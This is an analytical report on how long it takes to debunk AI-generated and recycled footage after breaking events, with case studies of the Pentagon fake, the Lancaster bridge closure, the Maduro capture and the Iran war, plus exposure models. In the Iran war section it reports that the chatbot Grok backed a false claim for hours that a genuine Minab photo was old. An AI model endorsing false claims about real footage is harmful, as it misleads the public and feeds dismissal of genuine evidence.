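# Verification Lag: Synthetic Footage in the First Hours of Breaking News

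## What is the verification lag, and how is it measured?

The verification lag is the time between the first public appearance of a claim or clip and a reliable, published verdict on it. It matters most in breaking news, when people look for pictures of an event before any trustworthy source has released them and may find false footage instead, either synthetic or recycled. Synthetic footage is video or images that AI generated, wholly or in part, and that someone presents as a record of the event. Recycled footage is real footage of another time or place, or a scene from a video game, with a caption that ties it to the current event.

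Usually, witnesses post about an event, and a false clip appears among the real ones. An authority, such as a fire service or a ministry, then contradicts what the clip shows, perhaps without mentioning the clip. A newsroom or fact-checker publishes a verdict, and if things go well, a correction eventually reaches the people looking at the post. Here is an invented case with clock times.

| Time | What happens |
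|---|---|
| 09:00 | A fire breaks out at a chemical plant |
| 09:05 | Workers post the first real pictures |
| 09:20 | An AI-generated clip of an exploding tank appears on TikTok |
| 09:50 | An account on X posts a copy as live footage, and the copy takes off |
| 10:30 | The fire service announces that no tank has exploded |
| 13:20 | A fact-checker publishes a verdict on the clip |
| 15:50 | A correction appears under the post on X |

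The verification lag here is four hours, from 09:20 to 13:20. A researcher who never found the TikTok original would start counting at 09:50 and report a lag of three and a half hours. Counting from the fire gives four hours and twenty minutes. If the fire service's announcement counts as a verdict, the lag is 70 minutes.

The correction delay is a different interval, measured for a single post from its publication until the people who see it also see a correction. The delay is six hours for the post on X. The TikTok post never gets a correction, so it has no delay to average, and a careless study would leave it out.

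Researchers studying Community Notes have to make the same choices. X users write these corrections, and X shows one on a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) separates three timestamps for each post: its publication, the writing of a note, and the note's display. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 notes on health posts, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours before a note received a verdict of helpful or not helpful. The first number measures how fast volunteers write, but a reader of the post has to wait for both steps. Usually no note appears, because 87.9% of the notes never collected enough votes for any verdict.

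Researchers can also estimate a lag without timing individual claims. *Hoaxy* (2016) compared the volume of tweets linking to fake news sites with the volume linking to fact-checking sites, and found that the two series matched best when one was shifted by about 13 hours. That figure describes two streams of traffic, based on a limited number of examples, and is little help in determining how long any particular hoax went unanswered.

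*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-generated images as false evidence, shows spread and verification as parallel processes in a diagram and marks the window in which people may act on an image that nobody has verified. One of its cases is the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023. The diagram has no time scale, which is sensible because whether four hours is fast enough to verify a clip depends on its engagement half-life (the time by which a post has received half of all the views or interactions it will ever get).

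### Three questions behind a verdict

Calling footage "false" can mean at least three things: that AI made it, that it doesn't show the place and time its caption claims, or that the event didn't happen. Some of these can be true when others are not, as happened at the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea.

A Ukrainian drone reportedly hit the Kerch Bridge at about 5:38 a.m. local time on November 16, 2026 (Newdick, *Russia's Prized Kerch Bridge Struck In Ukrainian Drone Onslaught*, 2026). That day an Instagram account called SUETA posted a video of the supposed damage, with a caption describing a broken road surface in at least two places and a deformed arch. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the video was made with Google's AI. Google's detector picked up SynthID, the hidden watermark that the company's generators add to their output, and a second tool rated the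 clip 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The bridge in the video did not match an Associated Press photograph of the real one, and the damage changed from scene to scene.

AI generated the file, which did not show the Kerch Bridge. But the attack was real, and the caption was partly right. As Newdick reported, footage on Russian television showed a deformed arch, and satellite imagery was consistent with it.

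The answers also came at different speeds. The Russian-installed governor of Crimea had confirmed the strike by about midday, when Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Crimea bridge in 1,300-drone barrage* (2026) still described the damage as apparently minor. Timestamps on Lead Stories' archived copies of the detector pages suggest that it ran its detectors late that evening, some twenty hours after the strike. Then a second attack overnight brought down one of the arches, as The Insider's *Kerch Bridge linking mainland Russia with occupied Crimea partially collapses* (2026) reported, and Lead Stories had to update its article. The video was still fake, but anyone who had taken that to mean the bridge was fine was now badly wrong.

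Sometimes a video's origin is clear from the start but the event it shows is false. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an AI-generated label when it was posted. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because the emergency was invented. Recycled footage involves no AI and quite possibly shows a real event, but it is presented with the wrong place or year, so a newsroom that checks only for AI will miss it. In *Regulating Reality*, a study of how companies, civil society and governments handle synthetic media, Leibowicz (2025) concluded that manipulation without AI may do just as much harm.

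The available counts cover only what fact-checkers chose to check, and they don't really show how much false footage in crises is synthetic and how much is recycled. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked claims, found that AI-generated images had been extremely rare and then rose quickly to a sizable share. When its data ended in late 2023, pictures in a false context still outnumbered pictures with altered or fabricated content. In *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checkers, 210 of 1,361 fact-checking articles, or 15%, dealt with content that AI had created or altered. EDMO attributed that month's rise mostly to AI-generated "fan cams" of the soccer World Cup, which have little to do with emergencies. EDMO's later *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated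 content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories with the widest circulation in Europe.

### Where the measurements go wrong

The starting point for measuring the lag is often a guess. In October 2026 another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) dealt with a video of a giant wave swallowing a ship. Copies labeled as AI-generated had been online since at least March, which shows that synthetic footage can itself be recycled, and the original creator remains unknown. The lag is about seven months if measured from March, but much shorter if measured from when someone posted the clip as real. The later start seems better, because until then there was no false claim to check.

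Copies on other platforms make this worse. A November Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined a clip of huge waves at Gordon's Bay in South Africa, which a Threads post had presented as real. An earlier version on TikTok carried that platform's AI label. The label was therefore public before the false post, but on a different platform from the people who needed it. A study confined to one platform would have missed that the label came first.

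Some posts also disappear before researchers can collect them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) draws on more than 20 months of fact-checked posts on X, but only those still available at the time of collection. It is hard to know whether such gaps make the measured delay too long or too short. If people delete posts soon after a correction, the sample loses the quickest corrections and the average delay looks too long. If platforms remove the worst clips before anyone writes a correction, the sample instead loses some of the clips that went uncorrected.

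Studying only debunked claims is probably the largest source of distortion. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, avoided it by starting from the rumors. They took 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories that researchers had logged on Twitter (now X) around the 2022 US midterm elections, confirmed by hand that the earliest post for each story belonged to it, and then searched Google for fact-checks. They found fact-checks for 63 of the stories (47%). Fact-checkers had covered all nine rumors about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being unable to vote. An archive of fact-checks therefore over-represents claims that are easy to refute.

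Among the 63 fact-checked rumors, the median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumor did. By then, 79% of the posts about a typical rumor had already appeared. The four-day median understates the lag because it excludes the 72 rumors for which Wack and colleagues found no fact-check. If those are included, the median rumor has no fact-check at all.

Volunteer fact-checkers leave a similar gap. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on X and found that claims people judged harder to check were less likely to receive a public note. The falsehoods that never get a verdict may well be the more convincing ones.

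The classic measurement for breaking news itself comes from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), which followed Twitter rumors around nine events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team identified the tweet that settled each rumor, where they could find one. True rumors took a median of about 2 hours to resolve, and false ones more than 14. But 103 of the 330 rumor threads stayed unverified, and the journalists found no resolving tweet for another 98, so the timings cover only 129 threads. Collection also began only after the journalists had flagged an event, so the team may have missed the first tweets.

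### Counting the claims that nobody checks

Survival analysis, which models the time until an event occurs, is a standard way to keep unresolved cases in the data. It treats them as right-censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by the end of observation. A clip that has gone 24 hours without a verdict, for example, has a lag of more than 24 hours. Leaving such clips out makes verification look faster than it is.

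Suppose researchers follow five clips. Three get verdicts, after 2, 5 and 10 hours. One disappears unverified after 6 hours, and the last is still unverified when observation stops at 24 hours. The median lag of the three verified clips is 5 hours. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the usual survival estimate, uses all five clips. Each time a verdict arrives, it multiplies the share still unverified by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of verdicts at that moment and n is the number of clips still under observation and unverified just before it. The share falls to 4/5, or 0.8, at 2 hours, and by a quarter, to 0.6, at 5 hours. At 10 hours, one of the two remaining clips gets its verdict, and the share halves to 0.3. This is the first time the share falls below one half, so the estimated median lag is 10 hours, twice the median for the verified clips alone.

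The method needs a defensible starting point. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) uses it to study how long bad citations survive, and starts the clock only when a paper is both cited on Wikipedia and officially retracted, since before that there is nothing to fix. The method also assumes that items that drop out of view had the same prospects as those that stayed. Deletion breaks that assumption whenever people take a clip down because someone has exposed it.

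*When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies statistical censoring to online discussion. It uses 448 threads from r/moltbook and 417 from r/openclaw, two Reddit forums about AI agents, collected between January 1 and February 6, 2026. Its measure, time-to-first-verification, is the time from the original post to the first comment containing a verification cue, which can be a word such as "source" or "evidence", a link, or a phrase like "I checked". Threads with no cue are censored at the end of the data, so one posted on January 1 contributes five weeks without verification, while one posted in early February contributes only a few days.

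Shi and DiFranzo then compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest. In r/moltbook, popular threads were more likely to get a cue (33.0% against 16.1%), but it came later, after a median of 4.21 hours, compared with 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) in less popular threads. In r/openclaw, both medians were zero, although the popular threads had a longer tail of late cues. The medians cover only threads where a cue appeared, which was 37 of the 112 popular threads in r/moltbook. Shi and DiFranzo warn against comparing these medians with the censored figures.

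They suggest that visible popularity makes people assume someone else has already checked. That may be true, but how long threads stay active could also explain the pattern. A quiet thread may go inactive within the hour, so any request for a source has to come early, while a busy thread stays open to late ones. The analysis is descriptive, with no regression models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

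The 4.21 hours is not a reliable estimate of the verification lag after a bombing or a flood. A comment asking for a source only starts verification, and the lag lasts until there is a verdict. "High visibility" in r/moltbook meant a score above 5.25, which is a handful of upvotes. Forum users were not reporting on an emergency, and there were no officials to contradict them. The study also left out deleted posts and comments, which in a crisis could include the clip itself.

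## What happened in the first hours of recent cases?

Emergencies are often better documented than forum threads because stock exchanges, fire departments and railways log events to the minute. Reporters reconstructed almost every step of the best-documented case, though it is more than three years old and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

### The Pentagon explosion that never happened

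On the morning of May 22, 2023, an image of black smoke beside a large official-looking building spread on Twitter with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, found that a verified account calling itself a news organization had tweeted it at about 8:42 a.m., but could not confirm that this was the first tweet. The claim reached a much larger audience more than an hour later, when accounts that traders follow repeated it.

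The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* traces the next twenty minutes. At 10:06 an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no known connection to the Bloomberg news agency, tweeted a text-only "initial report" of a large explosion to its 650,000 followers. Another market-news account, with 386,000 followers, made the same claim within the minute and gave Twitter as its source. At 10:11 an account called Bloomberg Feed, also unconnected to the real Bloomberg, posted the claim with the image. It had fewer than 1,000 followers, but it had a blue check mark, which by then anyone could buy. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers. CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reported that the Indian channel Republic TV then aired the image, citing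 RT.

Nate Hiner, a captain who handled emergency communications for the fire department in Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon stands, got his first call about the explosion at 10:10. He had received no alert from the department's dispatch software, and his data terminal, which lists every active 911 incident in Arlington, showed nothing near the Pentagon. He looked on Twitter for eyewitnesses and found only the image. It took him about five minutes to realize that the reports were false. He then contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police force, and by 10:27 he had posted a denial. About twelve of the seventeen minutes between the call and his denial passed after he knew the reports were false. The Pentagon's denial got out slightly earlier, at 10:24, when Walter Bloomberg relayed it.

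The verification lag was at least an hour and three quarters, counted from the 8:42 tweet. The claim spread fastest in the last 20 minutes or so, after the 10:06 tweets.

Stock prices give an unusually exact record of the reaction. According to CNN, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and recovered fully by 10:13. Accounts of the fall in the broader S&P 500 range from less than 0.2% to about 0.3%. Prices of gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose, according to *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023).

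The market had recovered 11 minutes before the first official denial reached Twitter, so the denial can't have caused the recovery. Doubts from other users may have helped. Before officials spoke, Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat had pointed out that the fence in the image melted into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else was posting pictures or describing the blast. Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, found that one account that had spread the image backed away from it 11 minutes later. Traders may also have noticed that no news agency was confirming the story.

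A text-only headline in the style of a news agency seems to have contributed more to the fall in prices than the AI-generated image did. The image had been on Twitter for more than an hour, but prices started to fall in the same minute that the headline appeared. They had already reached their low when Bloomberg Feed added the picture. Some traders had probably seen the image elsewhere, so it may have played a part, but the timing casts doubt on the Los Angeles Times's description of this as possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a market newsletter, told Marcelo that many such moves come from software that reads headlines and trades on them within milliseconds. If so, no fire department could have spoken soon enough to prevent the fall, which was over by the time Hiner's phone rang.

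The claim also had a much larger audience than the denial. Walter Bloomberg's false tweet had more than 730,000 views by 1:50 p.m., while the Pentagon police's retweet of the local denial had 78,000 by 4 p.m. The police account had no check mark. The lasting harm was small, though. Republic TV withdrew its report, RT deleted its tweet, and presumably only people who sold during the few minutes of the dip lost money.

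### A railway bridge in Lancaster

Waters and Hiner both took the lack of other witnesses as a sign of a hoax. That reasoning is sound on a weekday morning next to one of the best-known buildings in the United States, but much less useful for a railway bridge in the north of England after midnight.

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire at 11:23 p.m. on December 3, 2025, according to British Geological Survey data in the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025). Somebody then posted an image of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster with part of its wall collapsed and rubble on the ground. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the image at 12:30 a.m. and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge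 Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that the disruption affected 32 passenger and freight trains and reached as far as Scotland. The text of 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* describes the 32 services as delayed, although several headlines said "cancelled".

The exact time of the first post is unknown. If whoever made the image was exploiting the earthquake, it appeared at most 67 minutes before Network Rail heard of it. In that case, the line reopened between an hour and a half and a little over two and a half hours after the first post.

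This fake resembled its real location more closely than the Pentagon one did. Hiner said the building in the Pentagon image looked like nothing in Arlington, whereas PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) describes the Lancaster picture as an AI-edited photo. Editing a real photograph keeps much of the real place in it, and Wu and colleagues list recognizable local details among the features that make an emergency image more believable. Naomi Owusu, who runs a live-publishing company, later said that the light was too intense, the fallen stones looked oddly fresh, and a metal fence that normally stands there was missing, but she accepted that none of these details proved the image was fake. A local resident might have noticed the missing fence, but it would be reckless to keep trains running on that evidence alone.

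Owusu also argued for a clear process for checking such images before anyone acts on them. In *Railways*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the transport minister Lord Hendy (2025) defended acting and checking at the same time. He said that Network Rail had treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under its usual protocol, response teams warn or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while others compare the report with what drivers have seen, CCTV, and sensors that monitor the structure. Hendy argued that checking during the response gives an answer sooner without putting anyone at risk.

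Hendy is surely right that stopping the trains should come before checking the bridge. Stopping them for a fake causes some delay, while running them over a damaged bridge could kill people. So a faster check would not have prevented the closure, though it could have shortened it. Hendy didn't give times for the individual checks, so it's hard to tell whether cameras or sensors could have shown that the bridge was safe before the engineers did.

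Network Rail needed to know whether the bridge was damaged, not where the image came from. An inspection would have answered that equally well if the image had been a genuine photograph of another bridge. A BBC reporter also visited the bridge, and the BBC ran the image through a chatbot that found signs of AI, but this mattered for the news story, not for deciding whether trains could run.

The harm was limited mainly because of the time of day. The rail expert Tony Miles told the BBC that most traffic at that time was freight and sleeper trains, and that sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. The same image during the morning commute would have delayed far more people. The British Transport Police said they knew of the incident but were not investigating it.

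### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The false reports in Arlington and Lancaster described events that had not happened, while the event in Venezuela was real but there were no pictures of it.

At 4:21 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, January 3, 2026, Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that US forces had struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, according to CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026). Later that morning Trump posted a photograph of Maduro aboard a US warship. ANI's *Trump releases photo of Maduro in custody* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 11:55 a.m. in Washington, so the photograph appeared at most about seven and a half hours after the announcement. The interval was an information vacuum, a period when the public wants more pictures or facts than reliable sources have released.

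In Spain, where it was already mid-morning, a man who goes by the name Ian Weber asked Google's image generator for a grainy photo of Maduro in the hands of American troops. He cropped out the visible watermark and posted the result on X within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement. In an AFP interview carried by Malay Mail (2026), Weber said he had wanted to see whether an account with 78 followers could make a picture go viral.

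Much bigger accounts helped the image spread. The American activist Benny Johnson put it in a Facebook post that users shared 14,000 times, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, found an arrest image on the official account of the Portuguese party Chega and in a post by a Polish member of the European Parliament. One Spanish-language post of it on X had 2.6 million views. Lakić (2026), in *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*, found that several news websites in the Bosnian-language area had also published an alleged arrest photo on the day of the raid.

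Fact-checkers were reasonably quick. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* reports that members of its network of European broadcasters' verification teams used Google's hidden SynthID watermark to expose the arrest imagery as fake hours before the White House released a real photo. They probably did so by about 10 a.m. in Washington, a little over five hours after Weber's post.

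The checkers' job was harder because copies had changed as they spread. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes the most common early version as looking like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker, and the checkers had to find a cleaner copy before they could examine it properly. The official photograph didn't settle everything at once either. A caption in El Litoral's *La foto de Nicolás Maduro detenido rumbo a Estados Unidos* says only that it shows what Trump "describes as" Maduro on board the ship, and notes white edges suggesting that someone had photographed a print.

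The arrest picture was one of many. RNZ (2026) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, identified seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos of the operation, which together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. The count excludes Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, as well as any item NewsGuard didn't find. But one person can account for several views, and some viewers must have known the pictures were fake.

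Old pictures and videos spread widely alongside synthetic ones. A picture of an American soldier with a hooded prisoner was from the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003, according to RNZ, although Gooch, in *Fake AI-generated videos shared by Musk about Venezuela received millions of views*, describes what seems to be the same picture as AI-generated. Trump posted video of a huge crowd in Caracas supposedly celebrating Maduro's fall. It came from a protest in July 2024, and the same clip had 2.2 million views in a post by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found a video with more than a million views that claimed to show crowds backing Maduro after the raid, but was from a march the previous November.

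Benjamin Dubow of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Gooch that the fakes Elon Musk and others shared didn't convey anything very different from what had happened. This seems fair for the arrest picture. US forces had captured Maduro, though readers who believed the picture had the wrong idea of the troops' uniforms and Maduro's clothes. The fake video of the Kerch Bridge after the November 2026 strike also illustrated a real event.

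Dubow's point is less convincing for the videos of celebrating crowds. One that Musk reposted, showing Venezuelans weeping with gratitude toward Trump, had between five and six million views by most counts. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien point out that Venezuelans' feelings were mixed, with joy and hope alongside fear about what would follow. No one could check the video's portrayal of public opinion by inspecting a site, as a fire captain or railway engineer might. PolitiFact based its case against the video on details such as a girl who vanishes from the background and flags with the wrong number or arrangement of stars. *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal* (Brumfiel, 2026) includes a user asking why the media aren't showing such huge celebrations, so some viewers were already treating the fakes as evidence against the press.

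One false claim was easy to check physically. An altered photograph appeared to show that US forces had bombed the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, and Colombia's president Gustavo Petro shared the claim. On Monday, two days after the raid, the Hugo Chávez Foundation posted a video of the intact building, with a phone in the shot showing Sunday's date. This was the same sort of proof as the inspection in Lancaster, but it took far longer, perhaps because no trains were being held up.

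The fakes also made people doubt real pictures. Tal Hagin, an analyst who helped trace the arrest image to Weber, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people were dismissing genuine videos as AI because they didn't want them to be true. Hagin worried that someone who has seen Maduro in custody in five different outfits may decide every such picture is fake.

Weber replied to his own post on Monday to say that he had made the image with AI, but hardly anyone engaged with the reply. He left the original up, saying that fact-checkers might need it to trace the image. Other Maduro fakes lasted even longer. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated 'Maduro in detention' image as real* (2026) found that several Taiwanese news outlets presented a picture of Maduro in a solitary cell as real in March, about two months after fact-checkers exposed it in early January. The newsrooms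 had failed to look for the existing fact-check.

### The first days of the Iran war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and within days Iranian retaliation had spread the war to several Gulf states. A war produces many events at once, and false clips mix with real ones for each of them. On March 4 Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, said the war might already have produced more viral AI-generated videos and images than any earlier conflict, though this was his impression rather than a count. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a roundup of its members' work from about the same date, gives few times for individual clips, so it shows the mixture of footage better than it shows how fast anyone checked it.

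In Dubai, a strike did hit an airport terminal, but some of the pictures of the airport burning were fake. An AI-generated video showed a rocket causing a huge explosion at the Burj Khalifa, while genuine videos showed smoke near the building. A checker who confirmed only that there had been explosions in Dubai could easily have let the fake video through. Recycled footage needed different checks. A clip that prominent accounts shared as the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh showed an earlier car accident in the city.

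Some of the misleading material came from governments. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice AI-generated. The message was presumably the one he wanted to send, but viewers could still believe that he had spoken those words himself.

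The worst confusion surrounded an attack on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed at least 168 people, many of them children. Social media users accused RTVE and other news organizations of illustrating it with an old picture from a 2021 attack in Kabul. The picture was real and showed Minab, but X's chatbot Grok backed the accusation for hours. Meanwhile, Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated image of a schoolbag spattered with blood. The fake image probably made real photographs of the attack easier to dismiss. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by passing off real footage as fake.

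Journalists in the Spotlight network located the school through geolocation, matching visible features with maps, satellite images or other pictures. Satellite imagery placed the school near two buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which the journalists identified from signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos confirmed the area. This evidence established where the attack had happened but could not show who had carried it out. False claims about the attacker also circulated, including one that the Revolutionary Guard had accepted responsibility.

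Hagin and others explain the Maduro fakes by the shortage of real pictures, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the previous Iranian war. On June 13, 2025, as reports of explosions in Tehran came in, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh, who work from Canada, prepared for the usual wave of old photographs with new captions but found none. According to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an analysis published by EDMO, residents had already filled social media with their own graphic footage, so there was no gap for old pictures to fill. Instead, people falsely claimed that real photographs were fake. Some insisted that a picture of a body in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria.

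This lasted about a day at most. Once Iran retaliated with missiles, AI-generated videos and images spread on Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Western social media. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper with ties to the Iranian state, posted a video of Tel Aviv in ruins that came from a TikTok account specializing in AI-generated scenes of destruction. Other pictures supposedly showed Israeli F-35 fighter jets that Iran had shot down. Iranian officials and media kept repeating the F-35 claim until state television withdrew it on July 10, almost four weeks after the first strikes.

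Factnameh's observation about June 13 is useful, but it reflects one organization's experience of one day and includes no count of the posts examined. It also explains only some kinds of fakes. Genuine footage of a strike may well satisfy people who want to see it, leaving less demand for old or invented pictures. But nobody could film Tel Aviv in ruins or a wrecked F-35, because neither existed, and Iranian state media had an obvious interest in showing both. Releasing authentic pictures sooner might therefore have done a lot to counter the Maduro arrest image but very little to counter the F-35 images.

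Rules about what people may publish can make real pictures even scarcer. The United Arab Emirates has strict rules, and during the 2026 strikes some well-known Germans in Dubai said they had deleted material because they weren't sure what they could post. Many influencers there published near-identical assurances that the city was safe. The deletions and the assurances both made it harder for people outside to tell which dramatic videos were real.

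The table compares the four cases, using local time for Arlington and Lancaster and Washington time for Maduro.

| Case | First false item | First contradiction | What settled the matter | Harm done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, May 22, 2023 | Image on Facebook, then on Twitter by about 8:42 a.m.; claim takes off at 10:06 | Doubts from Twitter users, then a Pentagon denial at 10:24 | Emergency records showing no incident, and the fire department's denial by 10:27 | Dow falls about 80 points and recovers within seven minutes; Indian television airs the claim |
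| Lancaster, December 3–4, 2025 | Image of the bridge, probably between 11:23 p.m. and 12:30 a.m. | No public one known before the line reopened at about 2 a.m. | Engineers' inspection of the bridge | Line closed for about an hour and a half; 32 trains delayed |
| Maduro, January 3, 2026 | Weber's arrest image, by about 4:41 a.m. | Fact-checkers' verdict, hours before the official photo | Watermark check, then an official photo by 11:55 a.m.; Weber's admission two days later | Politicians and news sites present the image as real; some viewers dismiss genuine videos |
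| Iran war, from February 28, 2026 | Many clips in the first days; no reliable time for the first | Different for each clip; BBC Verify posts corrections daily | Geolocation, satellite images and watermark checks | Confusion about damage in Dubai; hours of claims that a real photo from Minab was fake |

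## How much of the audience sees false footage before a correction?

Fact-checkers exposed the fake picture of Maduro's arrest a little over five hours after it appeared. Whether that was early or late depends on how quickly the picture reached most of its audience. Researchers measure this speed with the engagement half-life, the time a post takes to collect half its views or interactions. They usually stop counting after a day or so and treat that total as final.

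Ordinary posts on X get their views quickly. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over 11 hours, and again after 24 hours. The median tweet reached half of its 24-hour views in 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes because a minority of tweets took much longer. Ordinary tweets get few views, however. In a larger sample that the same researchers followed for about half an hour, the median was seven.

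Posts that attract attention seem to last longer. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed the reposts of 237,677 English-language posts for 36 hours each. Volunteers had proposed a Community Note for every post. The half-life averaged 6.25 hours for posts where X eventually showed a note and 5.75 hours for the rest. A note should shorten the half-life by discouraging later reposts, which suggests that the posts with notes lasted longer for some other reason, perhaps because they were more popular.

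Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found that posts whose proposed notes never got enough ratings to appear received about half of their retweets in the first five hours and 80% in the first 16. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe the latter figure as 80% of a post's audience, but Renault and colleagues counted retweets, and views may come earlier or later.

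News videos on YouTube have a similar half-life. For *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025), Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer collected hourly view counts for 48,406 videos from 624 channels in 75 countries. The median video reached half of its first-day views in six hours, and a quarter of the videos did so within four. In a separate sample, the median was 5.58 hours for American channels and 5.92 for German ones. Most of the channels had many subscribers, so the figures may not apply to a clip from an unknown account.

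Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, writes that the median half-life of viral posts can be under two hours. That is close to the figure for ordinary tweets, but the repost data suggest a half-life nearer six hours for posts large enough to draw a note. Two hours is therefore a fairly pessimistic, though not absurd, assumption for a false clip that goes viral.

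### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that a post's views decay exponentially, so that each half-life brings half of the views still to come. If the half-life is h and a correction appears L hours after the post, the share of views still to come is 2^(−L/h). The share that came before the correction is

1 − 2^(−L/h).

The table gives this share for three half-lives.

| Correction appears after | Half-life of 80 minutes | Half-life of 2 hours | Half-life of 6 hours |
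|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 50% | 21% |
| 6 hours | 96% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 15.3 hours | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 83% |

The delay in the last row is close to the average wait of about 15.5 hours that Renault and colleagues found for a note on X. A correction has to arrive within about 15% of a half-life to appear before 90% of the views, or within 18 minutes if the half-life is two hours.

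L is the correction delay, not the verification lag. In the invented case of the chemical plant, the verdict came three and a half hours after the post on X, and the correction came six hours after it. With a half-life of two hours, 70% of the views came before the verdict and 87.5% before the correction. So 17% of the audience saw the clip uncorrected after someone had established that it was false.

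Average exposure has to be calculated clip by clip, with uncorrected clips counted at 100%, because putting the average delay into the formula gives a different result. For example, two clips might have equal audiences and a half-life of two hours, with one corrected after an hour and the other after 11. The average delay is six hours, for which the formula gives 87.5%. But 29% of the first clip's views and 98% of the second's came before the correction, an average of about 64%. Adding a third clip with the same audience and no correction raises the average to 76%.

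Attention to real posts doesn't decay exponentially either. With a half-life of five hours, the formula predicts that 89% of retweets come within 16 hours, but Renault and colleagues observed 80%. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views peaked 72 seconds after posting, on average, and that the view counts of many tweets followed a logarithmic curve, rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A logarithmic curve that ends at 24 hours and has a half-life of two hours puts 20% of the views in the first 20 minutes, 72% in the first six hours and 91% in the first 15.3 hours. If the logarithmic curve fits better, more people see the footage before a very fast correction than the formula predicts, and fewer see it before a late one.

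Views can also keep accumulating well past the first day. In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), the median social media item took about three days to collect 95% of its views. An exponential curve with a half-life of two hours reaches 95% in under nine hours.

### Late surges and copies

The formula fails more seriously when a post suddenly reaches a new audience. The claim about the Pentagon began spreading widely 84 minutes after its first known tweet. With a two-hour half-life, the formula would give 38% of the audience as already reached by then, though the claim had barely spread.

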